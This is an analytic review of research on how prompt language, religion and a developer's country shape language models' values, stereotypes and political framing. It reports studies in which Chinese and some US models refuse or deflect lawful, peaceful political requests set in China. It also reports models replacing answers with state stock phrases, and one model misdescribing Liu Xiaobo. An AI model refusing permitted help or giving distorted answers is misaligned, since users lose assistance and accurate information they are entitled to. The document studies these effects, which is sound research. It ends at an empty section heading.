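Even unimportant details of a prompt can change a model's answer. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, took questions from the European Values Study that professionals had translated into eight languages. They varied the language, the order of the answers, the labels and the last character of the prompt, which gave 5,760 versions of each question. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of more than 30 models, gave its most common answer only 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

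Consistency depended heavily on the question. The two largest models gave almost uniform answers on whether employers should favour men over women, but widely split answers on whether people have a duty to have children. All the consistent models gave language-specific answers to only some questions. Because humans did the translations, these results are stronger evidence of a language effect than most Political Compass studies provide.

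The earlier *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) paraphrased 8,000 questions and found models relatively consistent. Later work may have found less consistency partly because it used different questions, since models answer much more consistently on some topics than on others.

Results also depend on how researchers collect answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with national averages by rescaling answers to a 0–1 scale and averaging the squared differences. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When Mistral explained its reasoning, its distance from the United States was 0.022 if the researcher sampled many answers, but 0.188 if the model always chose the most probable next token. The same model can therefore appear fairly close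 to the US average or further from it than Germany is from Iran.

A model whose average answers closely match a population's can also combine answers in unusual ways. People's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. For instance, those who want a stronger role for religion may be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in people and in models. The correlations in the version of Mistral that looked most American differed more from Americans' than those of any two tested populations differed from each other.

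Another problem with forced-choice questions is that people rarely ask chatbots to answer them. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models expressed political positions more strongly in open answers, and often gave neutral answers or refused when the questions were multiple choice. Open answers are closer to normal use, but scoring them introduces the weaknesses of classifiers and LLM judges.

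Studying real conversations avoids the artificial format of surveys and tests. Anthropic examined the values that its Claude models express in everyday use and found that they varied most between warmth and rigour. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. The study covered more than 300,000 conversations from May 2026, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. But these results describe how Claude answers rather than its opinions on issues such as abortion or taxes, and the differences may arise because people ask for different kinds of help in each language.

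Some questions also fit one country better than another. *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, kept only items from international questionnaires that made sense in Sri Lanka. Weeber and colleagues avoided non-Western languages partly because the statements they used concerned European politics. Adapting a questionnaire makes it more relevant locally but makes its results harder to compare across countries.

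Despite these problems, there is good evidence that language affects some answers, because the effect appears with human translations, new machine translations and a second political test. The libertarian-left tendency also appears across several models and questionnaires. Exact coordinates and small differences between models are much less reliable. For recent models, there is reasonably good evidence that using a language does not by itself make answers resemble the opinions of its speakers, but this evidence comes mainly from forced-choice surveys.

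### Why answers about a government can change when general values do not

The questions in these studies cover different topics from those in the audits, in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. This may explain why the results seem to conflict. Texts about whether Chinese local elections are fair can differ sharply between languages, and state-coordinated wording is especially common in Chinese documents that name political leaders. Those texts are relevant to a question about Xi Jinping, but a general statement about taxes or divorce is not tied to one country's texts, so a model may respond to it using associations that it shares across languages.

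Post-training could widen this difference. Developers probably give models more examples about equality or abortion than about the courts of Tajikistan, and the manifesto experiment shows that the effects of such training can spread from English to other languages. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models leaned further left after post-training, at least on American questions in English. A model could therefore have the same general outlook in all its languages but still describe a particular government differently depending on the language.

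Results also depend on which languages are tested. In the audit of 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the national language mainly where the press was less free. That pattern suggests there would be little extra praise for governments in the five Western European languages that Weeber and colleagues tested.

Questionnaires may also miss differences that audits detect. Surveys of models often leave out questions about local parties and institutions because these are hard to compare across countries. Their answer options are also coarse. If a model's Chinese answer is slightly more favorable than its English one, a survey would record "agree" for both, while a judge comparing the two can pick the more favorable answer every time.

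*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians and voters, and found that models often had moderate overall scores because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics cancelled out. An average over dozens of questions about work and family could also hide a large shift in a model's answers about one government.

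## Religion in the answers of language models

Wikipedia's language editions differ more on religion than on politics, popular culture or science. If a model inherits each language's framing, the differences should therefore be clearest in its answers about religion, but few studies have tested this. Most tests on religion use only English, and those that use several languages have mostly found similar associations across them.

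### Stereotypes in several languages

In 2021 Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, strongly associated Muslims with violence. When they gave it the start of a sentence about Muslims, 66 percent of its completions mentioned terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5 to 15 percent for other religious groups. Developers later trained models to avoid such completions, but *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up research in which common Muslim names still brought out a less explicit form of the bias.

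Models from 2024 still made a similar association when a prompt forced them to choose between groups. Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025), in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, asked four models to write debates on terrorism, religion, women's rights and economic "backwardness" in seven languages. Each debate had a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, and the model had to choose each expert's background from five groups: Western, Arab, Indian, South Asian and African. The researchers shuffled the list of groups each time and collected 100,800 debates. A model with no preference would have given each group the stereotyped role about 20 percent of the time.

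The table shows how often the models gave that role to Arabs in the debates on religion.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 98.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.9% | 97.2% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 99.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 89.3% | 37.9% | 86.2% |

If the models had inherited a more favourable view of Arabs from Arabic text, the Arabic figures should be clearly lower than the English ones. Only Llama's figure was lower, and the drop was small. In Hindi, all four models chose Arabs less often and Indians more often, with Llama choosing Indians in 62 percent of debates. The language of the prompt can change which group a model chooses, but the Hindi prompts made the answers less flattering to Hindi speakers.

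The debates on terrorism show a weak effect in the other direction. All four models gave Arabs the stereotyped role less often in Arabic than in English, and mostly chose Africans instead. For GPT-4o, the share for Arabs fell from 89.3 percent in English to 78.5 percent in Arabic.

These percentages overstate how biased the models are, because the prompt told them to name a "stereotyped" group. A model could do that using only information about which groups people stereotype. Saeed and colleagues reply that an unbiased model would choose each group equally often. But an unbiased model with that information would still choose commonly stereotyped groups more often. The groups are also regional, and since most Muslims are not Arabs and some Arabs are Christians, the results are only indirect evidence about Islam.

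In another experiment, Demidova and colleagues (2024) had models simulate debates between Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in Arabic, English and Russian. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer et al., 2026) reports that Christianity won these debates disproportionately often in all three languages. Since most Arabic speakers are Muslims, this result fits better with models applying one dominant view in every language than with models keeping each language's framing. Arabic training text may also contribute, because Naous and colleagues found that it contains a lot of Western content.

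### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested how 20 recent models respond to someone considering a change of faith. In each prompt, the user had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. The researchers tested every pair of 14 options, including Catholic, Sunni, Hindu, Jehovah's Witness and atheist, in both directions. That made 182 prompts per model and 3,640 answers in total. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

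They then measured how unevenly each model treated joining and leaving:

asymmetry = average of |J − L| across the religions

Here J is the average rating when the user wants to join a religion, and L is the average when the user wants to leave it. Suppose a model averages 5 for joining Catholicism and 4 for leaving it, a difference of 1. If it averages 3 for joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and 5 for leaving them, the difference is 2. Across these two religions, its asymmetry is 1.5.

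Every model showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. On average, the models favoured joining over leaving most strongly for Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism. They favoured leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds of a model encouraging someone to leave were 58 percent higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds of it encouraging someone to join were 67 percent lower.

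The averages for joining and leaving Islam were similar. This does not show that the association with violence has disappeared, because the prompts gave the models little reason to mention violence.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call the asymmetries bias, since some of them may be reasonable. For example, when a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned about the psychological costs that former members report. The researchers also note that some religions do not accept new members, so an answer that discourages joining one may just describe its rules.

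The models' answers often differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max, strongly disfavoured it. American models were on both sides, so the split did not follow national lines. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of faith in general, while the other models tended to encourage them.

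The religions in the prompt explained about 30 percent of the variation in ratings, the choice of model 15 percent, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions 21 percent. Israelsen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the differences between models come largely from post-training, but they did not test any model before post-training, and the developers also used different training corpora.

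GPT-5.4 seems to be a reasonable judge. Six people also rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's score was within a point of their consensus 88 percent of the time. It rated Gemini's answers 0.8 points more encouraging than they did, so the study may overstate how encouraging Gemini's answers are.

All the prompts were in English, so the study cannot show whether the advice depends on language. Even if the advice did differ between languages, national framing might not be the reason. In some countries, people who leave Islam risk prosecution, and an answer in Persian would be better advice if it mentioned this. A multilingual version of the study would need to separate warnings about real dangers from judgements about the religions.

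### Whether models mention religion at all

A model can also frame a subject by leaving religion out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage, none of them directly about religion. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each answer mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, about 8 percent of the answers did.

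The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions by how much they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average was about 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Expectations were fairly high for a question about what to do after a year of mistakes, but the models almost never mentioned religion when answering it. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into those the user could fix, those that called for an apology and those nobody could change.

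Several choices make the gap look larger than it probably is:

- **Selection.** The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. Across all 343, the models probably mentioned religion more often.
- **The survey question.** People rated what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people. They might expect something different from a chatbot that knows nothing about them.
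- **The scoring.** GPT-5.4's answer about mistakes suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, but still scored zero.

The researchers also conclude that models mention religion more readily in answers to abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than in answers to practical ones. The evidence for this is unclear, because grief appears among the topics with the most religious mentions in one part of the paper and among those with the fewest in another.

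Most models mentioned religion at similarly low rates, although Grok 4.20 mentioned it much more often. The models may have learned to recommend therapists but not priests or imams from secular Western text, or from post-training that makes them cautious about religion. The survey covered only Americans, so it does not show how people elsewhere would see the models' answers, which might seem ordinary to Czechs but strange to Nigerians.

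Models behave very differently when a prompt names a religion. Khan and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion, which made 16 pairings. Three researchers each ran every prompt, producing 432 emails in total. Between 82 and 88 percent of the emails contained religious language, depending on the model and the type of decision.

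This result is less surprising given that 15 of the 16 pairings named at least one religion. When the prompt named no religion, none of the 27 emails contained religious language. A user who asks for an email from a Muslim adviser to a Muslim client may well want it to mention Islamic finance.

More worryingly, when the prompt gave the adviser's religion but not the client's, the emails brought up the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, model and decision. The client might have had a different religion or none.

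The emails also used Islamic terms such as "halal" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones such as "Grihastha", the householder stage of life. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training data with more text on Islamic finance. Another likely reason is that Islam has specific rules about interest, which makes it more relevant to a mortgage than Hinduism is.

Two researchers ran the same prompts in the same month, one in Japan and the other in the United States, and the amount of religious language in the answers barely differed. Both used English, so this shows only that the user's location had little effect.

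The two studies together suggest that models seldom bring up religion on their own but rely on it heavily once the prompt mentions it. Neither study tested whether the language of the prompt can have the same effect as naming a religion. For example, a model might recommend prayer in response to an Arabic question about grief but not in response to the same question in English.

### Hindus and Muslims in South Asia

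A country's name seems to affect which religion a model assumes. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to invent profiles of people, giving clues to their gender, ethnicity or age. Most of the profiles were of Christians or people with no religion, but in stories set in India, characters were Hindu by default.

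Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, collected 7,200 English-language stories from GPT-4 Turbo about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The researchers identified the religion in half of them from details such as gods, rituals and places of worship. When the prompt simply asked for a story, Hindus were significantly overrepresented compared with the census in all four states and for all three events. Muslims make up about 14 percent of India's population but rarely appeared.

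The researchers also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This made the characters' castes more varied but mostly left their religion unchanged. The exception was Odisha, where more stories described "tribal" rituals, though without naming a tribe. Stories set there also contained the most invented caste names.

Seth and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. Suppose 80 percent of the relevant text describes Hindu weddings and 20 percent describes Muslim ones. A model that wrote stories in those proportions would describe a Muslim wedding one time in five. But if training or the model's settings sharpened the probabilities, for example by squaring them and rescaling, the Hindu share would become

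0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

and only about one wedding in 17 would be Muslim. If so, a modest majority in a corpus could become a near-monopoly in the model's answers. Adding more text about Muslims might then help less than developers expect.

This mechanism is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could not see the training data. Almost all English text about weddings in Rajasthan may already describe Hindu weddings. The result also does not show whose framing the model learned. Indian writers might treat Hindu customs as the norm, but so might foreign writers who describe India for tourists. Running the same prompts in Hindi, Urdu and Tamil would help distinguish these explanations.

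Tests in South Asian languages give different results on which religion fares worse. Sadhu, Saha and Shahriyar (2024) tested models for religious bias in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, in *Social Bias in Large Language Models For Bangla*. According to Khan and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of the work, the models often put Islam in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones. This doesn't fit the idea that the models learned a favourable view of Islam from text from Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim. But many Bangla speakers live in India, where most people are Hindu, so Bangla text may combine two national framings.

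*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found the reverse, with higher bias scores for Hindus than for Muslims in several South Asian languages. The gap was largest when models wrote to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Bangla. The scores were based on a list of words linked to South Asian stereotypes, and the models often associated Hindu women with housework. A model could therefore score as biased against Hindus while describing Hinduism more favourably than Islam.

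*BharatBBQ* (2025) tests models on short scenarios in English and seven Indian languages. Some scenarios do not contain enough information to answer the question. The correct response is then "unknown", so a model that names a Hindu or a Muslim is relying on a stereotype. Across religion and 12 other categories, five families of open models showed significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English. This may be because post-training reduces bias most in English, or because the models understand the Indian languages less well.

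The results for religion in *BanStereoSet* (2024) are mixed. GPT-4o's stereotype score was 56 in Bangla and 47 in English, and Mistral and Gemma also scored higher in Bangla, but Llama 3.1 scored higher in English. GPT-4o's difference was far larger for stereotypes about people from particular regions, where it scored 82 in Bangla and 12 in English.

The source of the questions may explain the contrast. The questions on religion came from StereoSet, an English-language dataset, while those on regions did not come from an existing dataset. Tests that translate English stereotypes may miss associations typical of another country's texts.

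### Benchmarks from religious communities

Religious communities have begun to build their own tests. Wingate and colleagues belong to a consortium of four American universities with religious affiliations: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Its benchmark, AllFaith, includes questions its members wrote on topics such as workplace dress codes and whom to marry. The consortium has no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist university, but the researchers plan to include more faith communities.

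*IslamicMMLU* (2026) tests models' knowledge of Islam and cites two related efforts from 2025. IslamTrust, presented at a workshop for Muslims in machine learning, measures whether models follow Islamic values, and IslamicEval tests whether they invent Islamic content. For South Asia, *Beyond neutrality* introduces more than 2,400 entries on the norms of Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism and Islam, and uses them to test models in English and Bangla.

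Such benchmarks can reveal errors that outsiders would overlook, but they usually compare a model's answers with a religion's teachings, not with the way a particular country writes about that religion. Turkey and Iran are both mostly Muslim, but imams in Turkey are state employees, while a cleric holds Iran's highest political office. A model could answer every question about Islamic teachings correctly and still describe clergy in a typically Turkish or Iranian way.

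### How to test for religious framings

None of these studies compares a model's answers in each language with what that language's sources contain. The link networks that Ermann and Shepelyansky studied would be too crude for such a comparison. A better approach would be to start with concepts that different countries' texts describe differently:

- **Martyr.** Turkish newspapers use the usual word for martyr, *şehit*, for soldiers killed on duty, while Polish texts often use the Polish word for Catholic saints.
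- **Clergy.** Polish texts would mostly describe Catholic priests, and Persian ones Shia clerics with political power.
- **Blasphemy.** Iran can punish insults to the Prophet with death, while Poland has a milder law against offending religious feelings.

Turkish, Persian, Polish and Korean would be good languages to start with. Their Wikipedia editions differed most from the others on religion, and a large share of each language's speakers live in one country. Native speakers would read encyclopedia articles, news and schoolbooks from each country and list ten points typical of its texts on each concept. Researchers would then turn off a model's web search and ask it open questions, such as "What is a martyr?", many times in each language and in English.

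Raters would count how many of the points each answer covered. For Turkish, the score would be

gain = (T − E) − average of (T′ − E′)

T and E are the shares of the Turkish points that the Turkish and English answers cover. T′ and E′ are the same shares for each of the other countries' points. Suppose the Turkish answer covers six of the ten Turkish points and the English answer covers three, a difference of 0.3. If the Turkish answer's share of the other countries' points is also higher, by an average of 0.1, the gain is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This subtraction prevents a longer or more detailed answer from looking like a national framing.

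Neutral concepts such as hydrogen would serve as a check, since their gain should be close to zero. Translation needs particular care because *şehit* already suggests soldiers. The researchers should also ask questions that describe the idea without using the word, such as how people remember those who die for their faith or country.

A clear gain for religious concepts would suggest that models keep national framings. If the gain is near zero and every answer mostly covers points typical of English texts, the models have probably merged the framings. Testing Apertus before and after post-training would show whether post-training removed a framing. Researchers could also ask a model in English how people in Turkey understand martyrdom. If it gives the Turkish points then, but not when asked about martyrdom in Turkish, it has learned the framing but does not use it by default.

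Even with a gain, proving that a model inherited a framing from particular texts would take a training experiment. For example, one model could be trained on a Turkish corpus and another on the same corpus without its reports of soldiers' funerals.

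## Comparing models built in different countries

A model's slant may come from its developer rather than its training text, especially if the developer works under laws that restrict what a model can answer. If this is the main cause, models from different countries should differ even when asked the same question in the same language. They do differ, most clearly in what they refuse to discuss. But developers also choose the training corpus, so these differences could still come from the training text.

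### How 19 models describe political figures

The broadest comparison is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. It covers 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The researchers asked each model about 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports.

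The scoring had two steps. A model first answered a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read that description and rated the writer's probable opinion of Snowden from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers converted this rating to a score from 0 to 1. The first step resembles normal use, so it avoids some of the problems of forced-choice questionnaires.

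To find patterns, the researchers had GPT-4 tag each figure with labels such as "equality" or "Marxism", using the person's English Wikipedia summary. For each region, they averaged the scores of the figures under each of the 61 tags. They then subtracted the tag's average across regions, because models from every region rate some kinds of people favorably, and the region's own average, because some models rate everyone more favorably.

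The results are therefore relative. Suppose region A's models give human rights campaigners an average score of 0.8 and Marxists 0.6, while region B's models give both groups 0.6. After both subtractions, region A scores +0.05 for human rights and −0.05 for Marxism. Its models appear critical of Marxists, although both regions' models rated Marxists equally.

| Developer's region | Relatively favourable to figures linked to | Relatively critical of figures linked to |
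|---|---|---|
| Western countries | Human rights, equality, minority groups, peace | Nationalisation, Marxism |
| China | Economic control, support for China | Criticism of China |
| Russia | Anti-imperialism, nationalisation, Marxism | Involvement in corruption |
| Arabic countries | Centralisation, involvement in corruption | Human rights, equality, minority groups, peace |

The favourable entry for China comes from Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026), a news report on the journal version. Dolan also quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, who said the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter at the scale on which people use these models.

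Models from the same country differed too. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures linked to progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those linked to national sovereignty and centralised authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those linked to central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. National law is unlikely to explain the difference between Qwen and Wenxiaoyan, since both companies work under the same rules.

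Answers also varied with the language of the prompt. Those in Chinese were more favourable to China's supporters and much harsher on its critics, those in Russian were more critical of the West, and those in English, French and Spanish resembled each other.

The effects of region and language are hard to separate, because most of the Chinese, Russian and Gulf models supported only English and one other language. Half of the Gulf models' results are in Arabic, compared with 5 of the 42 model-language combinations from US and European companies, so some of the gap between regions could be an effect of language. Some of the gap between languages could also be an effect of region, since Chinese companies built four of the nine models tested in Chinese but only four of the 19 tested in English. Analyzing only the six models that answered in all six languages would give a cleaner estimate of the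 effect of language.

The most striking contrast is between Chinese models answering in Chinese and US models answering in English, which differ in both country and language. The US models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Each model also judged its own descriptions, so a regional difference could come from the descriptions or from how readily a model rates a text as positive. Having the same judge score every description would settle this.

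### Moral values differ much less

The developer's country makes almost no difference on general moral questions. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One questionnaire consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

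The researchers measured the match between models and people with cosine similarity, after adjusting for how high or low each person or model tended to rate everything. On the World Values Survey, models were on average 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. By my calculation from their regression, the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones.

Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese helped only slightly. Similarity rose by 0.042 when the survey's language matched a participant's country, by 0.038 when the assigned nationality did, and by 0.008 when the developer's country did.

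One possible reason is that Chinese and American companies train on much of the same English web text. Chinese developers may also have used answers from American models in post-training. The results do not conflict with those of Buyl and colleagues, because none of the 19 questions is about governments or politicians, the subjects on which Chinese law would be most likely to make a difference. Haslett and colleagues chose these questions partly because other sections of the survey, including questions about political regimes, lacked answers from Chinese participants.

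### What Chinese rules require

China regulates both the training data and the output of language models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2023, require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures do not apply to companies that develop models without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the main restrictions in the measures ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They also require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before launch.

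The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out detailed procedures, which took effect in November 2025:

- **Sources.** Developers must check a sample from each source before collecting data and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use that source.
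- **Filtering.** They must filter all training data to remove such content, for example with keywords or classifiers.
- **Foreign text.** They must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. Foreign text includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
- **Training.** They must treat the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality. The standard suggests post-training on examples that people have labelled for safety.
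- **Answers.** At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Models must refuse obviously extreme questions and attempts to obtain illegal content, but answer everything else.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports that violations of core socialist values are one of the main risk categories. Chinese providers must submit a 2,000-question test and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Their models may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless test questions.

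The rule on sources could remove far more than the banned content. Suppose a developer samples 100 articles from a Taiwanese newspaper, and six of them support independence. If those six count as undermining national unity, the developer must drop the whole newspaper, including articles on unrelated topics. Chinese law may therefore affect which framings a model can inherit, as well as what it is allowed to say, so training text and the law are overlapping explanations. It is unclear how strictly regulators enforce the rules on data, and most of the models in the studies described here came out before the standard took effect.

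### Refusals and fixed answers

A learned framing shapes a model's answer, whereas a refusal withholds the answer and a fixed answer replaces it with a stock statement. Training on web text alone is unlikely to produce many refusals, because web pages rarely contain them. Refusals are therefore better evidence of post-training, or of a filter that the provider runs alongside the model.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

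| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models' additional refusals were concentrated on the more sensitive ones.

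ChatGLM came out before the 2023 measures took effect, which may explain its low rate. Its academic origins may also explain it, and one model is too few to show what the measures changed. Pan and Xu do not claim that the measures caused the difference.

Some answers were wrong instead of missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese weapons scientist. Another, asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law and didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. The second answer is closer to a national framing, and it could come from training text or post-training.

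Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the effect of where a request is set. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and made versions set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
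|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7 percent against 32.6 percent). This was true even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censors also target collective action more than criticism.

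This is strong evidence that the refusals follow political rules about China, but not that Chinese law is the only cause. American models also refused much more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because their developers want to protect users from arrest.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that the Chinese models more often avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by directing users to official channels. These deflections, which a study counting only refusals would miss, made up 23 percent of the models' political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

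Fixed answers can also appear when a question has nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, and used Claude to judge the answers. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party and China's commitment to peaceful development. For the ten most affected topics, the table shows how often content about China substantially displaced the answer.

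| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic mattered more than the country's relations with China. Questions about cuisine or geography usually got normal answers, except for Taiwan, where even a question about food could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China.

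The stock phrases, such as "community with a shared future for mankind", are common in Chinese state media. A model could therefore have learned the wording in pretraining and the habit of using it in post-training. CEIAS asked each question once, through a service that routes requests to different providers, so some of the fixed answers may come from a provider's hidden instructions rather than from the model.

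### Changing the language but not the model

Waight and colleagues found that GPT and Claude, both American models, were more favourable to China in Chinese. The developer's own country and law cannot fully explain this, because they are the same whichever language the model uses. Chinese regulators do not control OpenAI or Anthropic, so they most likely influence these models through the training text.

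This is good evidence that the developer alone doesn't explain the results, although a model may also be adapting to its audience, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese. The effect also depends on the test. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal changes when researchers translated its questions about disputes between countries from English into Russian, French and Chinese.

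### Changing the developer but not the language

Asking Chinese and American models the same question in English removes the effect of the prompt's language. The refusal studies still found a large difference, while Haslett and colleagues found almost none in moral values. The earlier study of advice about changing faith also found no clear split between American and Chinese models.

Two companies' models often differ in size and age as well as in their corpora and post-training. A model's training text also doesn't always come from its developer's country. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the Russian model Vikhr builds on a model from the French company Mistral, and the Saudi model Silma builds on Google's Gemma. Most of what Vikhr and Silma learned from text therefore came from those earlier models.

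### Comparing a model before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the finished version. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* for seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were Chinese, two American and one French.

They wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and their order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the models' preferences usually reversed with the question, as a real preference should. The score is

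favourability = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Zero means no preference, and +1 means that the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose China. The table gives the English results for the Chinese models.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
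| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from almost no preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. GLM and Baichuan also moved towards China, Yi moved slightly away, and all three Western models moved away by 0.72 to 2.04.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. I think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that post-training can greatly change which country a model favours.

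Six of the seven models moved in the direction the researchers associated with their developers' countries. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 12.5 percent of the time. The expected direction was loosely defined for Western models, since any move away from China counted. In English, the finished French model was unfavourable to France as well.

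Even the result for Qwen depends on the method. When the researchers let it explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country.

The test may also miss framings that base models have learned. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so it might show no preference on the test but still describe real events in a one-sided way. The scenarios are invented, and they leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen. Training data can't contain opposing accounts of an incident that never happened, so the test measures preference for a country more than how the model frames that country's history.

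A fairer test would have each base model continue neutral openings about real subjects, such as "The 2019 protests in Hong Kong were", in several languages. If the Chinese-language continuations already favoured the government, pretraining must have contributed. Running the same openings through the finished model would show whether post-training had strengthened or removed that framing.

### Crossing the corpus with the post-training

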